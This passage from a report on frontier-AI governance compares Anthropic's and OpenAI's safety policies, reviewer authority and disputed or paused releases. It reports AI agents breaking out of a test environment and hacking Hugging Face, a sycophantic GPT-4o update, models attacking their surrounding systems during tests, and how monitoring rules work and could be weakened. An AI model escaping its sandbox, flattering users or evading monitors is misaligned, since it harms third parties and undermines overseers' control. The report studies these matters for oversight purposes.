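A reviewer has these powers only over the risks the framework covers. Anthropic's policy sets thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, for misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and for the automation of research. Williams and Freund point out that the February 2026 rewrite removed radiological and nuclear risks, along with references to cyber operations. Cyber operations had never been a formal category, but the old policy listed them as a capability under active assessment.

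So a tester at Anthropic who found the hospital flaw might have no grounds to invoke the Responsible Scaling Officer's veto. The company handles other dangers through other policies, and it can act cautiously when no rule requires it, as it did when it withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release. But the tester would have to ask for caution without being able to cite a breach of the Responsible Scaling Policy.

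OpenAI does track cybersecurity. A model reaches the High level if it can automate either entire attacks on reasonably well-protected targets or the discovery and use of important security flaws. Reviewers would first have to show that the hospital code met that description and that no safeguards report already dealt with the risk. A product team that wanted to launch on Friday could dispute either point without having to argue that the model was safe. The reviewers have an advantage when it isn't clear whether the framework covers a model, because the Safety Advisory Group makes the final decision.

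### Clauses that depend on rivals

Both companies allow for the possibility that a competitor will be less careful. OpenAI may lower its required safeguards if another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability and lacks comparable protection. It must first rigorously confirm the release and the lack of protection, then conclude that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and acknowledge the change publicly. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and share information to support that claim.

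If a rival has released a model that writes the same attack code as the one due on Friday, the head of product could argue that holding back protects nobody, since any hacker can use the rival's model. Sometimes that will be true, but the rival's model might be less reliable or more expensive, or its maker might fix it next week. Checking this takes time, and the clause's requirement for rigorous confirmation gives reviewers a reason to ask for more time. The clause also stops OpenAI from lowering its standards to the rival's level, though it still lets the least careful developer pull other developers' standards closer to its own.

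The first two versions of Anthropic's competitor clause let the company relax strict requirements. According to Williams and Freund, the first version allowed this only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second widened this to any case in which another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Since February 2026, Anthropic has started from more modest requirements, which it promises to tighten in certain circumstances.

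Anthropic sets out three such cases. Two concern "highly capable" models, meaning models that can replace the company's research staff at competitive cost, or whose contribution to AI research coincides with a doubling of the pace of progress. The first case applies if Anthropic has, or will soon have, such a model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. The company will then require a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, and will delay development and release as needed, as long as it believes it has a significant lead.

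In the second case, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model can make a strong safety argument. Anthropic will then match or exceed their overall risk reduction, again delaying if necessary. In the third case, a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost. Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything.

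The first of these promises applies when Anthropic is far ahead, which is when a delay would hurt it least. If several companies are close together and one of them is careless, neither promise of delay applies, although schedule pressure is likely to be worst then. Evidence that either promise applies will also be hard to get, because companies keep unreleased models secret, and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell. Anthropic reserves the right to pause in other circumstances and says it would strongly consider doing so, so reviewers can ask for a pause, but the policy doesn't entitle them to one.

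### The pause commitment that Anthropic dropped

In the May 2025 version of its policy, Anthropic described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Many readers took this as a promise to pause if the safeguards weren't ready. Anthropic removed the wording in version 3.0, in February 2026.

Anthropic gave three main reasons. First, the thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't prove that it was high. Longer laboratory studies took so much time that stronger models were available before they finished. Second, governments had moved more slowly on AI safety than the company had hoped. Third, some of the safeguards for later models might be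 impossible for one company to achieve. Anthropic cited a report in which the research organisation RAND judged that nobody could currently meet the highest of its security levels for protecting model weights. Anthropic considered defining its future requirements so that they were easy to meet, but decided that this would defeat their purpose.

These reasons stem from the same worry as in the race models, that if careful developers paused, the least careful ones would set the pace of development.

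Williams and Freund at first disliked the change, and they still think it makes the release of a model with unacceptable risks more likely. Under the old wording, such a release would have drawn heavy public criticism and perhaps a response from regulators, while a pause would have been a credible warning to everyone else. A risk report in which the company admits to high risk and then justifies going ahead will have less effect. They also fear that other companies will weaken their own promises without becoming as open. They think Anthropic could have kept more unconditional commitments, such as requiring board approval before it releases models above a certain capability level.

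Williams and Freund partly defend Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause. They doubt it would ever have paused, because an escape clause had always made the promise conditional, although some other commentators think the commitment was stronger. If Anthropic had kept the promise, it could have fallen behind or used the escape clause, and using the clause would have tempted it to understate how much risk it was adding. Williams and Freund think it was better to drop the promise openly and publish more about the risks. They also note that the company didn't weaken any existing safeguard, but they remain uneasy that it still sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

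Under the old rules, a finding that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause, so anyone who wanted to launch the model had a reason to dispute the finding. Williams and Freund describe this as an incentive for the company not to declare that it had reached a threshold. Reviewers can now report a high risk with less pressure to soften the result, because the report no longer stops anything automatically. But they also can no longer point to a rule, and must instead persuade two executives that the risks outweigh the benefits.

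On February 10, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) determined that Claude Opus 4.6 could not do the work of an entry-level researcher, which was a threshold in the old policy. Crossing it would have required the company to make a detailed case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. Anthropic admitted that ruling out this capability had become increasingly difficult and relied on more subjective judgment than it would like. It published a sabotage risk report anyway. The new policy then dropped the entry-level threshold and kept a much higher one. There is no evidence that anyone pressed the reviewers for a particular answer, but a subjective judgment that can trigger demanding requirements is an obvious place to apply pressure.

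### Reporting a breach

Anthropic employees who think the company has broken its own rules can report it internally to a choice of recipients, including the Responsible Scaling Officer and at least one executive who doesn't report to the officer. If the complaint concerns the officer's conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly, protect the person who reported, and update the board every quarter on all reports, justified or not. If a justified report involves a material safety risk, the company must tell the board promptly. A policy that took effect internally in February 2026 also lets employees ask informally whether something might be a breach.

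Staff can only report what they know about. Anthropic gives the unredacted risk report to at least 200 employees and a lightly redacted version to everyone with regular clearance, all of whom received the full text until July 2026. OpenAI records the Safety Advisory Group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation. An employee could therefore learn that leadership had overridden the reviewers. The framework requires OpenAI to explain publicly why it chose to release the model, but not to disclose the override.

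OpenAI's channel accepts complaints about how the company implements the framework as well as about violations. That may help a tester who thinks a test was badly rushed even though it met the letter of the rules. But the framework doesn't specify who investigates or when the board learns of a complaint. Neither company promises to hold a release during an investigation, so a complaint filed shortly before a launch would not by itself stop it.

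In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed some breaches of its own rules. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. It judged the risk minimal and extended the interval between rounds from three months to six, because the shorter one had encouraged rushed work. The longer interval gave testers time to do better work, but it also allowed a model to change more between tests. Anthropic now hires an outside party about once a year to check whether it followed its main procedures. That check could reveal a missing approval, but it does not cover whether an approval was wise.

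### Reorganisations and departures at OpenAI

Reviewers also need the time and standing to use the rules. The first version of OpenAI's framework assigned a named Preparedness team to run evaluations, forecast risks and report regularly to the Safety Advisory Group. The current version assigns duties to the advisory group, leadership and the board, but none to a Preparedness team. OpenAI can therefore reorganise the people who produce the evidence without changing the framework.

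In July 2024 OpenAI moved its head of Preparedness, Aleksander Mądry, to research on AI reasoning. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, left the post in spring 2025 to work on healthcare uses of AI. By then the company had spread the preparedness work over several teams and made the advisory group responsible for governing it. At the end of 2025 OpenAI was advertising for a new head of Preparedness.

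In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had dissolved the team that assessed catastrophic model risks. It dated the change to the end of July, a few weeks after the company's models broke out of a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026) relays the report, which the Financial Times did not withdraw, and OpenAI's denial. A spokesperson insisted that the team still existed and said that separate research leaders covered cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to Saachi Jain, the head of safety.

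The two accounts differ less than the headline suggests. In both, senior staff are in charge of separate subjects, and the main disagreement is over whether those people still make up a team. Constantin found no sign that anyone had lost a job, but argued that no single team now had the whole picture. That could matter for a model whose risks cross subjects, such as one that is good at hacking and also helps train its successor. The new arrangement may work as well as the old one if Jain or the advisory group puts the findings together, but the public accounts don't establish whether either does.

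Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's research on controlling very advanced AI, resigned in May 2024 and said publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Miles Brundage, the company's senior adviser on readiness for advanced AI, left that October, and OpenAI moved the members of Brundage's team to other departments. People who leave in protest may remember the disputes they lost better than those they won, and we can't tell from the departures how often leadership overruled its reviewers. But the departures do weaken the position of the reviewers who stay, because real authority rests partly on a record of having been right, and a new head has to build that record from the beginning.

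### A safety researcher on the board committee

In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI's nonprofit parent, added technical expertise to the company's oversight by appointing Paul Christiano to its board and to the Safety and Security Committee. Christiano once worked at OpenAI, founded the Alignment Research Center, and has advised the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Jordan News reports that he warned that the industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level.

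According to the Foundation's announcement, Christiano votes on the Foundation's board but is a non-voting observer on the company's. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) says Christiano is joining both boards, but the Foundation is the better source on its own appointment. Christiano can still examine the company's decisions through the committee, whose remit covers safety practices across OpenAI.

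A director who understands the tests is harder to mislead with a reassuring summary. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the superior is better informed and so depends less on whoever wrote the proposal. An executive who expects Christiano to ask about a rejected recommendation may also think harder before rejecting it. But under the Preparedness Framework, the committee gets its information from leadership, whose decisions it reviews. Outside assessors, who began work inside the company under OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* in November 2026, might provide another source. The framework itself does not give the tester who found the hospital flaw a direct way to reach Christiano before Friday.

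## AI releases that went ahead despite safety concerns or shortened tests

A company may not follow its written rules when a launch is a few days away. The public evidence of how companies behave at that point comes from a handful of disputed releases, most of them involving OpenAI.

Critics often describe four different situations as a company ignoring safety. In an override, a tester finds that a model will write attack code against hospitals, and the head of product reads the finding but launches anyway. In a bypassed review, the head of product launches without ever sending the model to the tester. In a shortened review, the tester gets four days to do three weeks of work and may never find the flaw. In a mistaken approval, the tester has plenty of time and runs every planned test, but misses the flaw and approves the model.

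A veto could prevent the override, but it would prevent a bypass only if something, such as a lock in the release software, stopped engineers from launching without the tester's signature. It would help with a shortened review only if the tester were willing to withhold approval until the work was done. It would not prevent a mistaken approval, which calls for better tests. Real cases often combine several of these problems.

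### The Bing test in India, 2022

Microsoft has invested billions of dollars in OpenAI and builds products on its models. The two companies ran a joint Deployment Safety Board, whose procedures Microsoft dates to 2021. They agreed on capability thresholds, and a model that reached one was supposed to be reviewed before its first release or its use in another product.

In 2022 Microsoft tested a new version of its Bing search engine in India. Some OpenAI employees believed that it contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, told The New York Times in June 2024 that he had heard Microsoft did not get the safety board's approval before the test. The reviewers apparently had not examined the model, so they had no finding for anyone to override.

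None of the published accounts gives a deadline for the India test or names the person who approved it. Microsoft ran the test, so it presumably made the decision, before the chatbot's wider release in February 2023. OpenAI's directors apparently didn't know about the test, and Altman did not tell them, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises an account by the journalist Keach Hagey. In winter 2022 he told them that the joint safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. One director, Helen Toner, later learned that it had approved only one. The directors could have objected to a bypass of the safety board, but they relied on the chief executive to tell them about it.

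Fortune (2023) reported that users in India seemed to have encountered the Bing chatbot's disturbing behavior months before the rest of the world did. Kokotajlo said the safety board learned of the test through reports that Bing was behaving strangely, and then did nothing to stop Microsoft from releasing the chatbot more broadly. After the February launch, the chatbot told New York Times columnist Kevin Roose that it loved him and wanted to escape from the search engine.

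Microsoft at first denied Kokotajlo's account. A spokesperson, Frank Shaw, said the India tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model, and that Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after a predecessor of the safety board had approved it. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, published before Microsoft changed its position, said readers hoping for dramatic allegations would be disappointed, because this was Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the article and Microsoft disputed it. Microsoft then reversed its denial. In a letter to Altman, two members of the US Congress, Warren and Trahan (2024), referred to Microsoft's "admission" that an early version of GPT-4 had run in India before safety approval.

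The India test is the clearest bypass in the public record, because Microsoft eventually confirmed it. The February launch is harder to classify. If Shaw was right that reviewers approved the technology, they made a mistake or did not consider this kind of behaviour serious enough to block a release. Digital Trends' *Microsoft may have ignored warnings about Bing Chat’s unhinged responses* relays a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had warned Microsoft about "inaccurate or bizarre" answers before the launch. If that report is correct, Microsoft also overrode its partner's advice. Semafor quotes a more favourable account from Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, who said that researchers, policy experts and engineers had worked together to study the potential harms.

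### A reported attempt to skip the safety board

Another account of a bypass comes from Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, who gave a sworn video deposition in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Altman. According to Harrison Dupré's *Under Threat of Perjury* (2026), Murati testified that Altman once told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal safety board. When asked whether Altman had been telling the truth, she said no.

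According to a brief summary by AI Directory, Murati checked Altman's claim with Jason Kwon, then the company's top lawyer, found that their accounts did not match, and made sure the board reviewed the model. The review went ahead because of Murati's rank. As chief technology officer, she could question the chief executive's word and call the top lawyer to check it. A tester who was told the same thing would probably have moved on to the next model.

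Murati's testimony under oath deserves more weight than an anonymous leak, though it is still one person's account of a private conversation. KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reported that the jury sided with Altman, but Musk's case was about OpenAI's change from a nonprofit into a for-profit company, so the verdict doesn't settle whether her account is accurate.

### GPT-4o in May 2024

OpenAI announced GPT-4o on May 13, 2024. It was the company's first big opportunity to apply the Preparedness Framework. A Washington Post investigation, which the Sun Journal republished, found that testers squeezed the framework's tests for catastrophic risks into one week, despite complaints from employees. Sources told Fortune (2024) that the tests took nine days.

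According to three people familiar with the matter, some members of the safety team felt pressure to rush to meet the May launch date that OpenAI's leaders had set. OpenAI had also invited employees to a launch party before the testing began, so a tester who found a serious problem that week would have had to raise it with colleagues who were already invited. The early invitation doesn't prove that the outcome was fixed, since many employees expected the model to pass.

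In the same article, a member of the Preparedness team anonymously defended the process, saying that a week was enough to complete the tests, although the timing had been "squeezed". The team had anticipated the problem and rehearsed in the weeks before, so that testing could start as soon as the model was ready. It had booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars, and had warned the Safety Advisory Group that there would be little time to analyse the results.

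The most useful preparation was a fallback plan, which the team agreed with Murati and other leaders in April. If the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. A plan like this makes it easier to act on bad test results, because the company can still launch on schedule. In the earlier worked example, where a delay meant a loss of 20, the company would hold a release only if the chance of a flaw was above 20%. If switching to a safe older version meant a loss of only 5, the company would switch whenever that chance was above 5%.

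The fallback could only help with dangers that a week of testing could reveal. It also depended on the advisory group recognising an alarming result while interpreting the tests in a hurry. OpenAI went ahead with the newer version, so the tests evidently produced nothing that leadership considered alarming enough to use the fallback.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said the company "didn't cut corners" but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. The company had held back some multimedia features for further safety work, and it committed to allowing more time in future. In material supplied for the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI says that more than 100 outside testers, working in 45 languages, had access to various snapshots of GPT-4o for several months before the launch. Both accounts can be true, because the outside testers could find many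 ordinary problems in early snapshots even though the staff who tested for catastrophic risks got about a week.

OpenAI shortened the safety review, but no account describes a reviewer recommending against the launch or the tests missing a catastrophic capability. If the launch did any harm, it was to the reviewers' authority, because employees saw the company treat its new safety process as something to finish in time for a party. Jan Leike resigned within days of the launch. In their August letter, Warren and Trahan asked OpenAI for a flowchart showing who could veto a release and when someone else could overrule that veto.

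### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

By OpenAI's own account, it updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT in April 2025 and withdrew the new version within days because the model had become sycophantic, meaning that it told users what they wanted to hear. Besides flattering them, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the model's sycophancy to several changes that had each looked beneficial. Reinforcement learning trains a model to give answers that score well on a set of reward signals, and OpenAI had added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a correct one. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

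Before the launch, the model did well on OpenAI's standard tests and in an A/B test, which compares the reactions of a small number of users given the new version with those of users on the old one. But OpenAI also asks experienced staff to spend time talking to each new model, and some of them reported that this one's behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of these testers explicitly named sycophancy, and some were more worried about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while, but its launch process had no specific test for it.

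OpenAI then had to decide whether these impressions alone were enough reason to hold back the update. It chose to launch, and later called this "the wrong call". OpenAI uses "we" throughout its account and doesn't name who decided or mention a deadline. This was the fifth major update to GPT-4o in about a year, and OpenAI didn't announce it in advance because it expected the changes to be subtle. The company seems to have gone ahead because of good user metrics, rather than to meet a launch date as in May 2024.

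OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's system message (its standing instructions) to reduce the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Staff gave slightly different public explanations. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, the model designer Aidan McLaughlin said the update had launched with a system message that had unintended effects, while Joanne Jang, the head of model behaviour, said the company "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it used user feedback.

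OpenAI went ahead with this launch after specialists in model behaviour expressed a vague unease, though they had not recommended stopping it. The formal safety tests, which could have blocked the launch, mistakenly cleared it. So it is only partly accurate to describe the case, as people often do, as a company overruling a warning from its safety testers.

It's also unclear whether the testers would have used a veto if they'd had one. Experienced testers may feel uneasy about many updates that turn out to be harmless, and OpenAI gave no figures on how often this happens. If the testers had similar doubts about all four earlier updates, launching the fifth was more reasonable than it looks in hindsight.

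### What OpenAI changed about blocking a launch

Before the update, some of OpenAI's tests could block a launch, while others mainly provided information. The blocking tests focused mostly on direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI also measured hallucination (inventing facts) and deception, but more to track progress than to block launches. In its May 2025 account, it promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as reasons to block a launch.

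| Finding | Before the April 2025 update | After |
|---|---|---|
| The model helps malicious users do direct harm | Could block a launch | Can still block a launch |
| The model hallucinates or deceives | Mainly used to track progress | Can block a launch |
| The model is sycophantic | No specific test in the launch process | New tests, and can block a launch |
| Testers have a bad impression but no measurement | Good results from users could outweigh it | Can block a launch even if users like the model |

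The change in the last row is the biggest concession, because it lets a tester's judgment count before anyone has built a test for the problem. OpenAI also planned to let volunteers try some models early and give direct feedback, which could reveal more than thumbs-up ratings do.

OpenAI's new policy expanded the list of findings that can stop a release, but gave no one a new right to insist on stopping it. OpenAI committed to blocking launches over such findings, but did not specify who would make that decision or what a tester could do if a manager considered the tester's impression too vague. Under the Preparedness Framework, leadership still makes the final decision on severe risks, and sycophancy is not one of the risks the framework tracks. A tester with concerns about an update would have a stronger argument than in April 2025, but would still have to persuade someone else to block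 the release.

The April update was easy to reverse because ChatGPT runs on servers that OpenAI controls. But a company can't recall attack code that a customer has already copied, so a plan to release a model, monitor it and withdraw it if problems appear is much less reassuring for the dangers that safety reviewers worry about most.

### Shorter tests and late safety reports

Testers also complained about time on models other than GPT-4o. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days. Windows Central quotes a critic who blamed growing demand for the technology and called the rush "reckless" and "a recipe for disaster". It also mentions speculation that testers would have less than a week with o3, OpenAI's next reasoning model. OpenAI replied that its safety practices remained very rigorous and suggested it was unfair to say it had reduced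 testing.

The number of days spent on testing is a rough measure of how thorough it was. Automated tests can do in an afternoon what once took a team several weeks, so a company could shorten its reviews without making them worse. Knowing which planned tests the staff dropped, and whether they tested the version that customers received, would be more informative, but the reports on OpenAI include neither detail.

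Some companies have also released models before publishing the results of their safety tests. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but published its model card, the document that summarises a model's testing and limits, weeks later. In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, as CyberScoop noted. OpenAI says it describes its safety testing publicly for "big new launches", but it decides which launches count as big. SplxAI, a firm that tests AI systems for weaknesses and has a commercial interest in finding them, then examined GPT-4.1 and found it three times as likely as its predecessor to get around safeguards and allow deliberate misuse.

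Until a company publishes its safety report, outsiders can't tell whether it shortened the review or skipped part of it. If the report is late, they also can't compare the reviewers' findings with the decision to launch while there is still time to object. A late report doesn't prove the tests were late, since a company may test a model thoroughly and be slow to write up the results.

OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex was the company's first model to reach the "High" level for cybersecurity risk. In February 2026, safety experts told Fortune that OpenAI had failed to add safeguards against misalignment that its own framework required. These safeguards are meant to catch a model that deceives people, hides its abilities or otherwise works against its developers' intentions. OpenAI replied that the framework did not require them in this case. In July, experts again questioned whether the company had properly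 put these safeguards in place, this time for large-scale use inside OpenAI (Fortune, 2026).

OpenAI either bypassed one of its own requirements, as the experts claimed, or followed a rule that was narrower than many readers had assumed. The public dispute doesn't reveal what the company's own reviewers recommended, so the case can't be counted as an override. It does show that a company can get past a requirement by reading it narrowly, which is less visible than overruling a reviewer.

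### What leaks and post-mortems leave out

Almost everything known about these cases comes from leaks, former employees, or companies explaining a failure that the public had already noticed. Employees who speak to reporters are more likely to be unhappy with a decision than content with it, and former employees may not know what happened after they left. A company that writes its own post-mortem chooses what to include. OpenAI published its account of April 2025 only because users noticed the change within days, and it might never have published one for a subtler fault.

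Warren and Trahan observed in 2024 that OpenAI's employees seemed to have made their safety concerns public only after a product was released. By then people know how the release turned out, so a doubt that seemed minor before the release can look like a clear warning.

Employees have also had strong reasons to keep quiet. Until May 2024, OpenAI's standard exit papers barred departing staff from criticising the company, at the risk of losing equity they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused to sign and was prepared to give up about $1.7 million, most of what he owned. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's equity, and it dropped the clause. Three researchers dismissed by OpenAI warned that their dismissals could discourage staff from raising concerns or working with independent experts (IBTimes UK, *OpenAI Fires Three AI Safety Researchers*, 2026). Dismissals can have this effect whatever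 the company's reasons, since the remaining staff may not know them.

OpenAI's prominence here may reflect how much has become public about the company through resignations, a failed attempt to remove its chief executive, and a trial at which former leaders testified under oath. It doesn't mean that OpenAI's reviewers have less authority than reviewers elsewhere. A developer whose staff never talk to reporters could have a worse record and no known cases.

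The largest gap in the public record is objections that a company quietly accepted. If the tester who found the hospital flaw asks for two more weeks and the head of product agrees, the launch moves and no newspaper reports it. Only a few such decisions become public. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) covered one of them, OpenAI's choice to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra. This gap makes companies hard to compare. One company might accept 18 of the 20 serious objections its reviewers raise in a year, while another rejects the only two it receives. If every rejection leaks, both companies have a public record of two overrides, even though the first accepted 90% of its reviewers' objections and the second accepted none.

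## AI training and releases that were paused in 2026

Companies usually accept safety objections privately, but in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic announced that they had stopped, slowed or cancelled work on several models. The reasons ranged from a real attack on another company to disappointing test results. Both companies described their findings in much more detail than they described who had decided how to respond.

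### OpenAI's pause after the Hugging Face attack

In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke out of their test environment. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), they hacked Hugging Face, an online platform where developers share AI models, and four services that OpenAI did not name. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's move away from nonprofit control, says the attack involved more than 17,000 individual actions over a weekend.

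OpenAI immediately stopped its most advanced models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then decided job by job what could resume. It also halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. OpenAI disclosed this halt on August 18, apparently after it had ended, and said its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no figure. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

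The public accounts don't name the person who ordered the halt, but Altman clearly supported it. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* quotes him saying OpenAI had always promised to act if capabilities were "outstripping the pace of safety and alignment". The company described its new approach as going beyond the Preparedness Framework, which suggests that the halt came from leaders' judgment rather than a written trigger.

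Not For Private Gain's account implies that OpenAI could have stopped sooner. It says the agents managed to "regain" internet access, so OpenAI had apparently cut them off once before the main attack. It also says OpenAI's nonprofit should answer for how quickly staff resumed work with the same models after a partial fix. The later pause was also partial, since smaller-scale training and evaluations continued.

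Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, welcomed the pause and argued that pacing means a company giving itself "enough time" to meet a reasonable safety standard, rather than a fixed delay. Andrew Freedman, head of the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, called the pause a legitimate effort and said even more researchers would have left without it. Several senior safety staff had recently left, including Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems.

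If Freedman is right, reviewers had some real authority because the company could not easily replace them. But a reviewer who resigns can't object to the next release.

### Astra and the Critical threshold

While OpenAI was still securing its research systems, tests of an unreleased model called Astra gave it another reason to slow down. Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face attack. After a few days of results, the company concluded on the night of August 6 that it could not rule out that Astra had "Critical" cyber capability. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

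A model is Critical in this category if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal. OpenAI acted as soon as it could not rule out that Astra met either condition, without first requiring its testers to prove that it did.

OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and extended its monitoring to every use of the model as an agent. Many of the paused jobs had not resumed by August 18. The company prioritized moving safety and alignment work to the new, more secure environments.

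Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required the slowdown. The framework's rule on halting development applies only to Critical models, and in August OpenAI had not yet formally designated Astra as one. OpenAI therefore slowed the release before the rule strictly applied, but did not fully halt development.

OpenAI formally designated Astra as Critical on September 1, in the same announcement in which it judged the model's safeguards good enough for release. It had already restarted its large reinforcement learning run on August 28, although it was still holding back some smaller experiments, so the label itself never brought development to a complete stop. This may reflect good preparation, since the safeguards were ready by the time OpenAI applied the label. It also shows that the label's effect depends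 heavily on when a company decides it has enough evidence to apply it.

Expert-led assessments gave strong evidence that Astra was dangerous. In one, it built an attack that escaped a hardened browser's protections and ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. In another, it combined several operating system flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into full control.

OpenAI then had to show that it could contain these abilities. In tests with jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into giving forbidden help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. That left 8.5% for other safeguards to catch. OpenAI also tested whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its task, using the hardest tasks from the evaluation that had led to the Hugging Face attack. Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to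 do so in 56% of runs, and Astra never did.

These results support a release, but the company that wanted to release the model also designed the tests and judged the answers. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford warned that training a model to do better on the tests that exposed a problem may not fix the cause. He was commenting later, on another OpenAI model, but his concern applies particularly to a test modelled on an incident everyone at the company knew about.

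OpenAI released Astra later in September, but at first limited its most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. Like the fallback plan for GPT-4o, the limited release let the company act on a safety finding without giving up the whole launch.

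Less than four weeks passed between the August 6 finding and the judgment that Astra was safe enough to release. The public accounts don't show what the Safety Advisory Group recommended during that time, or whether any member wanted to wait longer. The framework gave the decision to leadership.

### Thirty minutes to rule out a breach

OpenAI's most important change for reviewers may be its 30-minute rule. When its monitors raise a serious alert about an activity, OpenAI expects the safety, security and research teams to pause that activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

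Under OpenAI's rule, a training run stops unless someone can show that nothing is wrong. Normally, the person who wants to stop a run has to show that something is wrong, the same burden engineers faced before the Challenger launch. An unfinished investigation usually helps whoever wants to carry on, but under this rule it leads to a pause. Researchers who want to protect their schedule therefore have a reason to keep clear records and help the safety team find an answer quickly.

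The new default also causes more needless pauses. Suppose the monitors raise 100 serious alerts, of which five are real breaches. In half an hour, the teams can clear 70 of the 95 false alarms and confirm two of the five breaches.

| Rule | Breaches paused | Breaches left running | False alarms paused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause only if the teams prove a breach | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Pause unless the teams prove a false alarm | 5 | 0 | 25 |

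With these invented numbers, OpenAI's rule stops three more breaches but causes 25 more needless pauses. That is worthwhile if letting a breach continue does more than about eight times as much harm as a needless pause. It probably does when staff can restart the job the same afternoon. Researchers will have a stronger reason to argue that an alert is false if it pauses a large run that is expensive to interrupt.

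A fast agent can also do a lot in half an hour. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors noticing a problem, so the alert and the investigation together could take an hour. If the Hugging Face attack lasted 48 hours, the agents averaged about 350 actions an hour.

OpenAI has since added faster controls. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the company's November account of its safeguards, describes a way to stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. If monitors detect that a model in training has reached the internet, the work stops automatically, so a hurried manager has no one to persuade until the decision to restart.

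The 30-minute rule has several gaps. OpenAI "expects" the teams to pause, but does not explain who makes the decision if the safety team is worried and the research team is sure the alarm is false, or who can restart the work. Somebody could also make the detectors less sensitive, which would reduce the number of alerts without changing the rule.

The rule covers only monitored activity. OpenAI requires this monitoring for reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as Sol. For Astra, it requires monitoring whenever the model uses tools. If a tester finds that a finished model will write attack code against hospitals, that finding doesn't trigger an alert, so the rule wouldn't stop the model's launch. OpenAI later proposed requiring safety documentation before any frontier run continues, which would extend the same default to whole training runs.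 But it calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and is still writing the framework for them.

OpenAI estimates that this monitoring takes extra computing power equal to roughly 20% of what the monitored models use to run, though the figure varies a lot between jobs. Unlike the burden of a two-week pause, this one lasts as long as the monitoring does. Rasmussen's account of drift suggests that managers will be tempted to trim the monitoring after a few months in which it seems to find nothing.

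### OpenAI's second pause and a cancelled launch

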